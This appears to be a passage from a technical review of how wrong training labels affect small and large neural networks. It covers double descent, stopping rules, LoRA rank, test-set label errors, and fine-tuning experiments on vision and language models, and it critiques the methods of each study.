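A network that has fitted every wrong label may still contain the right answers in a form that doesn't show in its outputs. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* argues this using addition modulo 113, for which a good solution is known. A network can do this addition with hidden units whose input and output weights each follow a cosine across the numbers 0 to 112. This solution is exact if the hidden units square their input.

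The networks in the experiment used a more common type of unit, but their weights were close to the same pattern. The experimenters found the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's output weights, kept only that frequency in all of the unit's weights, and deleted the rest. After this filtering, a network trained with 80% of its labels wrong got nearly every test sum right. A network made of only the deleted parts still reproduced most of the wrong labels and did poorly on new sums.

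The same idea worked less completely on a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer cut its fit to the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

An 80% noise rate is less severe here than it sounds, because the errors are spread over 112 wrong answers. For a given sum, each wrong answer gets only 0.7% of the labels on average, while the right one gets 20%. The filter also relies on knowing in advance that the solution is made of waves. When the experimenters instead ranked hidden units by a general measure of strength and kept the strongest, test accuracy improved much less, which suggests that the rule and the memorized errors share units. Nobody has a comparable filter for tasks like recognizing cats. The result is good evidence that a network can memorize errors without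 losing the rule, but its unfiltered answers still include those errors.

### Test error can fall twice in one training run

In the arithmetic experiments, which ran for 200,000 epochs, networks fitted all their training labels early, but test accuracy rose substantially only much later, a delay known as grokking. Someone who stopped the runs at perfect training accuracy would have concluded that large networks memorize noise and learn nothing.

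Nakkiran and colleagues had found a related pattern in image networks with noisy labels, which they call epoch-wise double descent. They define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no training error. Adding parameters raises this number, and so does training for longer. A single network can therefore pass through the interpolation threshold during training, just as a series of networks passes through it as they widen. What happens to test error depends on size:

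- A small network never reaches the threshold, and its test error keeps falling as it trains.
- A medium-sized network only just reaches it by the end. Test error falls and then rises, so stopping early is best.
- A large network passes through it. Test error falls, rises while the network fits the wrong labels, and then falls again.

### Two models and four stopping rules

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A large and a small model train on the same ten-class dataset with 20% of its labels wrong. The large model begins to fit the wrong labels at epoch 8 and the small one at epoch 20. Their accuracy on a clean test set is as follows:

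| Epoch | 8 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 88% | 80% | 76% | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Small model | 74% | 81% | 84% | 80% | 76% | 75% |

When both models train for the same number of epochs, the large model is 14 points ahead at epoch 8, 8 points behind at epoch 20 and 7 points ahead at epoch 200. This comparison shows the effect of swapping in a larger model and changing nothing else, but each result holds only for that length of training. The larger model also uses more computation, since each of its epochs takes more.

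Comparing models at the same epoch can also suggest a difference in robustness where there is none. If size only sped up training, so that the large model at epoch 8 was identical to the small one at epoch 20, their accuracies would still differ at almost every epoch.

Comparing models at equal training loss removes differences in training speed and tests whether models that fit their training labels equally closely do equally well on new examples. Suppose the large model reaches a training loss of 0.5 at epoch 15, with 80% test accuracy, and the small model reaches the same loss at epoch 60, with 76%. Two models can reach the same loss in different ways, though, one by fitting the correct labels very confidently and the other by fitting some of the wrong ones. If the experimenter knows which labels are wrong, matching the models on the share of wrong labels they fit would be a cleaner comparison.

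The best checkpoint saved during training reaches 88% accuracy for the large model and 84% for the small one. For a developer with a trustworthy validation set, this is the most useful comparison, because it shows the best model that each size can offer. It doesn't measure how much harm the wrong labels do later in training. It can also give a different ranking from the accuracy drop. If the best checkpoints trained on clean labels reached 94% and 88%, wrong labels would lower accuracy by 6 points for the large model and 4 for the small one, so the drop would favour the small model.

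Picking the best version is harder without clean validation labels. If the label errors are random, ranking the versions by their scores on noisy labels still tends to give the correct order. But if annotators regularly make the same mistake, a version that has learned that mistake may score higher than it should.

Forouzesh and colleagues estimate how prone a network is to memorizing without knowing which labels are wrong. During training, they regularly give a small batch of examples random labels and measure how much a single update on that batch would lower its loss. A network whose loss drops a lot is prone to memorizing. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, the running average of this measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong labels fitted. Choosing networks with high training accuracy and a low score gave an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with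 77.9% when choosing with full knowledge of which labels were wrong.

At the last checkpoint, after 200 epochs, the large model scores 82% and the small model 75%. If both models have fitted every label by then, this comparison measures how much harm interpolation does, which is the subject of theories of double descent and benign overfitting. If one of them hasn't, the result mixes the harm from fitted errors with the effect of unfinished training. A small model with too little capacity may never fit every label.

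These choices explain part of the disagreement in the literature. Nakkiran and colleagues mainly reported results at the end of very long runs, which makes the largest networks look good, and many of the effects they reported disappear at the best checkpoint. Developers who fine-tune large pretrained models often make only a few passes through the data, and a strong student can start to overfit a weak supervisor's labels within a single epoch, so the early columns of the table matter most for them.

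## What else changes when model size changes

Even when models are trained for comparable lengths, they rarely differ only in size. Researchers usually compare models that other people have released, which also differ in pretraining and tuning and sometimes need different fine-tuning methods. Some of these differences make large models look more robust and others make small models look more robust, so published results could conflict even if size itself had no effect.

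### Model family and pretraining data

In language research, small models are often older, so they differ from large models in more than size. GPT-2 and Llama-2, for example, also have different designs and were pretrained on very different amounts of text. This usually favours the larger model, because more pretraining gives it better features and it then needs fewer correct labels to find the pattern.

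Models within one family share a design but still differ in compute, because the compute needed per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. In the Pythia family, the 12-billion-parameter model needs about 170 times as much compute as the 70-million-parameter one on the same text. Stopping the large model's pretraining early would equalize compute, but the large model would then have seen less text.

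Pretraining data can also contain the test questions, because public benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. A model that has memorized the answers can recall them even after fine-tuning on bad labels. Since larger models memorize more of their training text, this contamination should make them look more robust. A model may also have seen the correct labels for the fine-tuning examples in pretraining, before an experimenter corrupted them, which can have the same effect. Using test questions written after the developers collected the pretraining data avoids contamination of the test set but not of the fine-tuning examples.

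### Full fine-tuning against low-rank adapters

Researchers can often afford to fine-tune every weight of a small model but not of a large one. For the large model they may use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new weights are

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, counts $r(d+k-r)$ numbers that the correction can set independently, and argues that LoRA cannot fit every possible labelling of a dataset with many more examples than that.

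Full fine-tuning of a small model with 768 by 768 matrices adjusts 589,824 parameters per matrix, while rank-16 LoRA on a large model with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices adjusts about 131,000. The large model then has less than a quarter as many trainable parameters per matrix for memorizing wrong labels. If it is more robust, the reason may be the adapter rather than the model's size.

Steele tested LoRA rank by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. With clean labels, every rank from 2 to 64 fitted over 99% of the training set after 50 epochs. With some labels wrong, ranks 2 and 4 could not fit the whole training set, while ranks 32 and 64 nearly did, even at 40% noise. The best rank at 30% noise was about 8. The experiment shows that rank limits memorization. It doesn't show how much of a gap between small and large models rank could explain, because all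 the noise was symmetric and Steele didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

Using LoRA with the same rank for every size doesn't make the comparison equal either. Steele derives a best rank proportional to

$$\left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\eta$ is the noise rate and $\alpha$ measures how well a low-rank correction can capture the task. At $\alpha = 1$, going from clean labels to 40% noise lowers the best rank by only 11%, but going from $d = 768$ to $d = 4{,}096$ lowers it by 43%.

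### Settings tuned at one size

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the best value depends on width. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the previous layer. If an update moves each incoming weight by 0.001 in the helpful direction, and each signal has strength 1, the unit's output moves by 0.26 when the previous layer has 256 units and by 2.0 when it has 2,048. A learning rate that suits the narrow network may therefore be much too high for the wide one.

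The maximal-update parameterization fixes this by rescaling each layer's starting weights and learning rate as the network widens, so that an update changes the layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. Researchers can then tune the learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. Attri and Guth used this method for their eight widths. The method doesn't determine the best weight decay, which also changed with width when Nakkiran and colleagues tuned it.

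Training recipes tuned on a small or standard network usually put larger networks at a disadvantage, as may have happened when Xue and colleagues tested ELR and DivideMix. But bad tuning can also make a network look more robust than it is. For example, if the learning rate is so low that the network is still in its early-learning phase when training ends, it will have fitted few of the wrong labels.

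### Ceilings and floors

Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, which distorts comparisons between models that start at different levels. Suppose wrong labels lower every model's log-odds of answering correctly, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1. A model with 98.2% accuracy falls to 95.3%, a drop of 3 points, while one with 88.1% falls to 73.1%, a drop of 15 points. A model with 4.7% accuracy would also lose only 3 points, because its accuracy is already close to zero.

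Easy tasks therefore make the more accurate model, usually the larger one, look better than it is, and very hard tasks do the same for the weaker model. Steele's news task was too easy to reveal much. Steele's method for finding wrong labels scored 91.5% with 20% noise and 90.9% with 40%, and ordinary training did just as well at 30%.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels are usually as fallible as training labels, and this can reverse a comparison. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, a model's measured accuracy is

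$$(1-e)\,a + e\,m,$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on the correctly labelled items and $m$ is the share of the wrong labels that it reproduces. Let 6% of the test labels be wrong. A model that is right on 90% of the clean items and matches 10% of the wrong labels scores 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 10% = 85.2%. A model that is right on 89% of the clean items and matches 30% of the wrong labels scores 85.5%, so the worse model wins.

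If 6% of test labels are wrong, a model that is one point worse on the correctly labelled items needs to match about 16 points more of the wrong labels to get the same score. At 12%, it needs only about 7 points more. A model can match that many wrong labels only if the errors follow a pattern that also appears in the training labels, which is likely when the same annotators labelled both sets. Experiments on real annotation errors have a related problem. If the test set contains the same errors as the training set, a model scores higher for learning them, so the test understates the accuracy drop.

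Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged items whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, though only a sample was checked in the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 2.9% for IMDB film reviews, 5.8% for ImageNet, 5.9% for CIFAR-100 and 10.1% for QuickDraw doodles.

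Correcting or removing these errors hardly changed how 34 pretrained ImageNet networks ranked on the full test set. But the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which workers had agreed on a different label. Here are some of the networks on those images, with the software library that supplied each one:

| Network | Matches the original, wrong label | Gives the corrected label |
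|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-34 (PyTorch) | 13.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 15.3% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% |
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% | 66.3% |

NASNet-large, the best network by the original labels, came 29th by the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 went from last to first.

Northcutt and colleagues tested when this would matter in practice by removing correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set. They then scored the networks on corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when that share rose from 2.9% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook the deeper VGG-19 when it rose by 5 percentage points. They concluded that small networks may be better where label errors are common.

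There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion:

- The networks' training labels never changed. The experiment shows how existing networks would do on more images of the kind that annotators get wrong, which is different from training on noisier labels.
- The ImageNet threshold looks too low. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images, so a crossing at 9% implies that ResNet-50 leads by only 0.9 points on the rest. ResNet-50 usually beats ResNet-18 by about six points on ImageNet, which would put the crossing near 41%.
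- The CIFAR-10 result rests on 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.
- The software library matters about as much as size. Six of the seven networks available in both libraries did worse in their Keras version, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and NASNet-large came only from Keras.
- The trend isn't consistent. On the ImageNet images, plain VGG networks did better with depth, from 70.4% for VGG-11 to 72.3% for VGG-19. The two versions of SqueezeNet, a network designed to be tiny, came 32nd and 33rd.
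- The choice of images may have favoured ResNets. A ResNet-50 supplied the predictions that flagged errors, and workers chose between the original label and the model's suggestion, so an image could enter the corrected set only if that suggestion was right.

The pattern in the other column, where larger ResNets matched more of the wrong labels, is harder to dismiss. Northcutt and colleagues did not determine whether it comes from noise in the training set, from years of tuning designs on this test set, or from a shift between training and test labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of computer code, describes the finding as if they had shown that larger models learned the errors in training.

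### Later corrections of benchmarks

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the newest relabelling of ImageNet's validation set, comes closest to a replication. Trained annotators marked the noticeable objects in each image, and the study found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the share that Northcutt and colleagues had confirmed. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class.

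Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the original and corrected labels. The strongest supervised model, EVA-02, gained 0.05 points from the correction, while GPT-5.4 gained 5.1. On single-class images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the correct answer 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1%, although EVA-02 was 14 points more accurate overall. This fits the finding that models trained closely on a benchmark's labels also learn its mistakes. But the two models differ in almost everything, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. The only close comparison is between two SigLIP2 models. The larger gained 2.3 points and the smaller 2.6, and the larger still scored higher.

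Correcting a benchmark's labels seldom changes which model scores best. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored 103 classifiers with corrected labels on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model got wrong. On the part taken from ImageNet, Kendall's $\tau$ between the original and corrected rankings was 0.93, where 1 means the same order, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that progress on the original labels still went with progress on corrected ones, though less closely than before. In *RePOPE* (2025), which corrected a test of whether vision-language models report objects that aren't in a picture, most models kept roughly their places, but InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-26B fell from near the top to the bottom. Both fell despite a threefold difference in size, which suggests that their shared family mattered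 more than size.

Guo's results also show a problem with testing only on hard images to keep accuracy from reaching a ceiling. By Volkov and colleagues' annotations, 11.1% of all the validation images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong. On a test set of such images, strong models lose accuracy for giving correct answers, which may hide an advantage of size.

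### Too few runs

Two copies of a network trained on the same labels from different random starting weights end up with different accuracies. The random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, doesn't systematically bias comparisons between sizes, but with few seeds a lucky run can look like an effect of size. Steele's method scored 86.5% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over two seeds, and ordinary training scored 88.0% on one seed, which is too few runs to tell which is better.

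Measuring robustness takes more runs than measuring accuracy. Comparing how much accuracy two model sizes lose to label noise involves four averages, one with clean labels and one with noisy labels for each size. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of $s$ and each average covers $n$ runs, the standard error of the comparison is $2s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s$ equal to 1 point, five runs per average give a standard error of 0.9 points, too large to reliably detect a one-point difference between the drops. Sixteen runs reduce it to 0.5 points. Networks near the interpolation threshold, where voting helped most, probably need the most runs.

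### A design that would isolate size

A fair test would combine these steps:

1. Take at least five sizes from one family, either trained from scratch or pretrained on the same text or images, and change one dimension, such as width, at a time.
2. Fine-tune every size the same way, preferably in full. If the largest model needs LoRA, run LoRA on the smaller ones too, at several ranks.
3. Tune the learning rate and weight decay separately at each size and noise level, with the same number of trials and a small clean validation set.
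4. Use symmetric, asymmetric and human errors at matching rates. On CIFAR-10, the artificial noise can copy the three noise rates of the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected.
5. Repeat each setting with several seeds, and draw new artificial errors each time as well as new starting weights.
6. Test on labels that several people have checked and, for pretrained models, on items newer than the pretraining data.
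7. Record clean-test accuracy and the share of wrong labels fitted throughout training, so that readers can compare the models at any stopping point.

Size would have an effect of its own if the loss in log-odds for a given amount of label noise changed steadily from the smallest model to the largest. If that loss rose with size under one kind of label error and fell under another, whether robustness grows with scale would depend on the kind of error.

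With five sizes, three kinds of noise at three rates, a clean baseline and five seeds, the design needs 250 final runs. Twelve tuning trials for each size and noise setting add 600. Attri and Guth completed 240 runs of small image networks in about 11.4 hours on one GPU, so 850 similar runs would take about 40 hours. Language models with billions of parameters need far more compute, which is presumably why most comparisons of them leave out several of these steps.

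## Pretrained vision models of different sizes

No published study seems to have run that design on pretrained image models. Most researchers test only one size of backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the features. Two studies compare two sizes each, but one has no clean baseline and the other shows its results only as curves, so neither reports a number for the accuracy drop at each size. Work on errors in pretraining labels covers more sizes but addresses a slightly different question.

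### Pretraining on billions of hashtags

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images and then tested them on ordinary tasks such as ImageNet. Hashtags are poor labels because users add irrelevant tags and leave out relevant ones, and nobody knows the noise rate.

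To test how much hashtag errors mattered, Mahajan and colleagues replaced some of the hashtags on about a billion images with others, drawn according to how common each one is, and pretrained a network with 193 million parameters on these images. They then froze the network and trained a linear readout on ImageNet's own labels, because full fine-tuning might have hidden the damage. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when they replaced 10% of the hashtags and by about 2% when they replaced 25%. They ran this test at only one network size.

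In other experiments, they pretrained networks with 43, 88 and 193 million parameters on datasets of 3.5 million to 3.5 billion images. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount, which was larger for larger networks. On object detection, the smallest network gained little from the larger hashtag datasets and sometimes did worse. After pretraining on 940 million images and full fine-tuning, networks with 193, 466 and 829 million parameters reached 84.2%, 85.1% and 85.4% on ImageNet. Without hashtag pretraining, accuracy levelled off at about 79.6% at 193 million parameters.

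Larger networks may have gained more because they resist wrong labels better, or because they make better use of any extra data. Telling these explanations apart would take a billion correctly labelled images.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the robustness to underfitting, since their networks were too small to fit so much data. They trained on each of the billion images only about twice, with about five images for every parameter, so the network had little chance to memorize wrong hashtags. If that is the reason, a network large enough to fit the wrong hashtags might be less robust. Like the ImageNet result at 50% noise, the noise test is therefore better evidence that plentiful data protects against label noise than that model size does.

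In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) pretrained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base on ImageNet and on two collections of captioned images, after corrupting up to 30% of the labels or captions. Noise of 5%, and sometimes 10%, slightly improved accuracy on new tasks when the test images resembled the training images, but even 5% noise reduced accuracy when they differed a lot. Chen and colleagues attribute both effects to changes in the features. As noise increased, the strongest direction in feature space weakened and the features spread over more directions, which the network used to fit the errors.

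The ResNet-50 and the ViT-Base behaved alike in these respects, but they differ in design as well as size. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), an earlier paper on the same problem, did not test large backbones, citing limited computing resources, and only conjectures that its findings would extend to them.

### Fine-tuning two sizes on wrong labels

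People who use pretrained models mostly encounter label errors in their own fine-tuning data. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels*, by Ahn, Kim and colleagues, comes closest to testing the effect of model size in this situation. They used CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, which leaves about 50 correct labels among the 500 images in each class. The correct label is still about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one.

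They compared the base and large versions, with about 86 million and 304 million parameters, of two models. One is a vision transformer pretrained on labelled images. The other is the image half of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. They trained a linear readout for 20 epochs or fine-tuned the whole network for five. Their own method, TURN, trains a readout first, uses it to pick out examples whose labels are probably correct, and fine-tunes the network on those. Here is the test accuracy for five of the nine methods they tried:

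| Training method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large (best / last) | CLIP Base | CLIP Large (best / last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, cross-entropy | 64.2% | 81.2% / 60.8% | 52.2% | 41.2% / 41.2% |
| Linear readout, noise-robust loss | 81.2% | 70.0% / 70.0% | 65.5% | 36.5% / 36.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, cross-entropy | 62.3% | 84.4% / 53.1% | 26.8% | 63.3% / 38.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, ELR | 63.5% | 80.2% / 49.8% | 32.3% | 68.2% / 48.3% |
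| TURN | 84.4% | 87.0% / 85.9% | 72.6% | 81.2% / 81.2% |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to do better. But they give two figures for each large model, apparently from the best and the last epoch, and only one for each base model, without saying which epoch it comes from. After ordinary full fine-tuning, ViT-Large is 22 points ahead of ViT-Base if the base figure comes from the best epoch, and 9 points behind if it comes from the last. ViT-Large beats ViT-Base in seven of the nine methods by its best figure and in four by its last. The experiment can therefore support either of the opposing views about size, depending on when training stops.

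The large version did better with TURN whichever figure one uses, by 1.5 to 2.7 points for the vision transformer and by 8.6 points for CLIP. This suggests that a developer who filters out doubtful labels should prefer the larger model. Ahn and colleagues did not train either size on clean labels, though, so we can't tell whether the larger model is more robust to label noise or just better at CIFAR-100.

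CLIP Large did much worse than CLIP Base with a linear readout. The cause is more likely to be unsuitable training settings than weaker features, since CLIP Large has the better features on clean CIFAR-100. CLIP Large also divides images into 14-by-14-pixel patches, which are smaller than those in the usual base versions. Ahn and colleagues also tested TURN on Clothing1M and WebVision, two large datasets with real label errors, but used only one size of each model there.

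Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*, compared ViT-Small and ViT-Base, which both have 12 layers and differ only in width. ViT-Base is twice as wide and so has about four times as many parameters. They pretrained both models without labels by hiding 60% or 75% of each image and training the network to fill in the hidden part. Then they fine-tuned on the same images, 27,132 chest X-rays in three classes and 100,000 pieces of tissue slides in nine, with symmetric label noise of 0% to 90%.

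Pretraining improved accuracy at both sizes, but ViT-Base was still less accurate after 50 epochs than at its best epoch. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to its size, and they had seen the same decline on the tissue slides when they trained ViT-Base from scratch. This fits the view that label noise harms larger models more, but only when training runs to the end. Both sizes also used the same learning rate, which changes a wider network's outputs more at each update, so ViT-Base may have started memorizing wrong labels sooner for that reason. With one of the two pretraining methods, ViT-Small was also pretrained on the tissue slides for 800 epochs and ViT-Base for only 400.

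### Better features in larger backbones

The argument that larger models resist noise better depends on their having better features, and for pretrained image models there is good evidence that they do. Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024), in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, classified each test photograph by a weighted vote among its nearest neighbours in feature space, without training a network. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels was as follows:

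| Pretraining | Base (86–87 million parameters) | Large (303–304 million) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, which fills in hidden patches | 45.2% | 56.2% |
| CLIP, which matches images and captions | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| DINOv2, which uses 142 million unlabelled images | 89.4% | 91.7% |

The large version scored highest in each family. If most of a photograph's neighbours belong to its own class, they can outvote a few wrong labels, so these figures suggest that larger backbones should tolerate random label errors better. But the type of pretraining mattered more than size. DINOv2 Base scored 33 points higher than MAE Large with less than a third of the parameters.

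Di Salvo and colleagues tested noisy labels mainly on DINOv2 Large, so they did not measure how the drop in accuracy changes with model size. With the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a linear readout fell from 99.4% to 98.5% at a noise rate of 9% and to 93.2% at 40%. On CIFAR-100, 40% human noise lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 83.1%. The 6-point drop on CIFAR-10 is an elevenfold increase in the error rate, from 0.6% to 6.8%, so with backbones this good, accuracy on an easy dataset can understate the damage from noise.

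The amount of data also mattered. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained the readout on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs per class, it lost 26.7 points under 60% symmetric noise, compared with 15.8 points when they used 100 per class. The backbone was the same, so this supports the view that data matter more than model size.

A theory by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, helps to explain why freezing the backbone changes the question. For each input, they compare how far the true class leads its rivals under noisy labels with how far it leads under clean ones. If a photograph is certainly a cat but its noisy labels would be "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "truck" 10%, the lead over "dog" shrinks from 1 to 0.3, and its relative signal strength is 0.3. Suppose the strength exceeds $\kappa$ for all but a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible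 on the $n$ noisy labels, as if they were all correct, then has an expected error above the lowest achievable of at most about

$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, where $V$ measures how rich the set of available classifiers is. The theorem assumes that this set contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. With two classes and random flips, $\kappa$ is $1-2\eta$, which gives the same $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ increase in the number of labels needed as the older theory.

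For a linear readout, $V$ depends on the number of features and classes, not on the frozen backbone's parameter count. Going from a base to a large vision transformer multiplies the parameters by 3.5 but raises the number of features only from 768 to 1,024. A larger frozen backbone can therefore provide better features with little extra capacity to memorize. No backbone can remove $\epsilon$, which includes the inputs whose noisy labels favour a wrong class.

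The size of the classifier trained on top of a frozen backbone also seems to matter little, at least in one experiment. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) froze DINOv2 Base and used its features for 25,331 photographs of skin lesions to train a linear readout with about 6,000 parameters and a two-layer network with about 200,000. At 40% symmetric noise, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) fell by 21.3 points from 62.2% for the readout and by 23.0 points from 68.4% for the two-layer network, about a third of clean accuracy in each case. The two-layer network stayed ahead at every noise rate. Training stopped early when the network stopped improving, which probably limited memorization.

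Features that work better with clean labels are not always more robust to noise, however. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares ViT-Base models that start from ImageNet, DINOv2 or the newer DINOv3 weights, trained on 15,000 chest X-rays with 0% to 40% symmetric label noise. DINOv3 did best with clean labels, but its lead shrank as noise increased, and at 40% it came last. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with a condition above one without it. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUROC fell by 33.9 points with DINOv3, 18.5 with DINOv2 and 1.2 with ImageNet weights. These models are all the same size, so if a comparison of model sizes also changes the pretraining, readers could easily attribute a difference like this to size.

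### When the features do not fit the task

Gu and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made networks more robust to label noise on everyday photographs but not on the lymph-node scans of PatchCamelyon. They argue that this is because pretrained features help only if they separate the classes of the new task.

Di Salvo and colleagues' results show a similar contrast with a much stronger backbone. Their linear readout on DINOv2 Large had 7,007 training images of skin lesions, seven times as many as in its CIFAR-10 test with 100 photographs per class. It still lost more accuracy on the lesions under each kind of noise:

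| Noise | Drop on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Drop on 7,007 skin images |
|---|---|---|
| 60% symmetric | 15.8 points | 18.7 points |
| 30% asymmetric | 6.0 points | 9.7 points |
| 40% instance-dependent | 8.8 points | 24.3 points |

The comparison is inexact because the skin dataset has seven classes and the asymmetric errors followed a different pattern. Still, the harder task lost more accuracy to noise here, whereas Gu and colleagues found that harder tasks usually lose less.

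Pretraining can help with label noise on medical images too. When Khanal and colleagues pretrained on the tissue slides instead of everyday photographs, pretraining helped most at high noise rates. A larger ImageNet backbone would presumably have more capacity to memorize label errors on PatchCamelyon, without features that fit the slides any better. If so, larger models are most likely to be harmed more by label noise on tasks of this kind, especially when developers fine-tune every weight. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying model size on PatchCamelyon.

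## Fine-tuned language models of different sizes

Experiments with language models cover a wider range of sizes than those with image models, but they keep even fewer other factors constant. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* covers the widest range, training GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The largest has about 56 times as many parameters as the smallest.

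### Three models on three tasks

Each model learned to write its answer as text. The tasks were to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English sentences into French. The training sets had 10,000 examples each for sentiment and question answering, and 20,000 for translation. The experimenters made 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers wrong by flipping the sentiment or substituting an unrelated answer or translation. They tested the models on 1,000 clean examples per task.

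All scores run from 0 to 100. They are accuracy for sentiment, F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) for question answering, and BLEU (overlap of word sequences with a reference translation) for translation. The last two columns follow from the scores:

| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | Drop at 40% | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 15.8 | 17% |
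| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 36.7 | 39% |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 3.9 | 11% |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 18.3 | 27% |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 11.8 | 14% |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64% |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 2.1 | 5% |
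| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 1.6 | 3% |

When 40% of the training answers were wrong, Llama-2 had the highest final score on every task, but GPT-2 had the smallest drop on question answering. GPT-2's drop on that task was 8 points smaller than Llama-2's in absolute terms, but less than 3 percentage points smaller in relative terms. On translation, GPT-2 lost only about one BLEU point more than Qwen2, but its total loss was nearly two thirds of its score. GPT-2 scored only 5.1 on translation after clean training, which means it could hardly translate at all, so its drop is weak evidence about robustness.

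The paper concludes that noise harmed smaller models more on sentiment and translation, and larger models more on question answering. Its figures only loosely support this. On sentiment, Qwen2 lost more than twice as many points as GPT-2, although it has four times as many parameters. Qwen2 also lost the most on question answering. The drop follows the order of model size only on translation.

Qwen2 scored 70.0% on sentiment before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on reviews with 40% of the labels wrong lowered that score by 12 points. In question answering, fine-tuning on clean data raised GPT-2 from 8.1 to 35.5, Qwen2 from 41.0 to 68.0 and Llama-2 from 20.0 to 85.7. With 40% wrong answers in the training data, GPT-2 kept 86% of that gain, Llama-2 82% and Qwen2 32%. By this measure, the smallest and largest models were almost equally robust, and the middle one was much less so.

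### Scores that do not fall steadily

Llama-2's question-answering score is 22 points higher with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. Extra wrong answers are very unlikely to have helped that much, so at least one run must be unrepresentative. The ranking of the three models also depends on the noise rate, since Llama-2 has the largest drop at 30%, 33.5 points, but the second largest at 40%.

The paper suggests that Llama-2's training becomes unstable near a critical noise level, but the training settings may have contributed to the instability. For question answering, Llama-2's learning rate was ten times that of the other two models, and its batch size was 8 instead of 32. Larger steps based on fewer examples make training more erratic, especially when a third of the answers are wrong.

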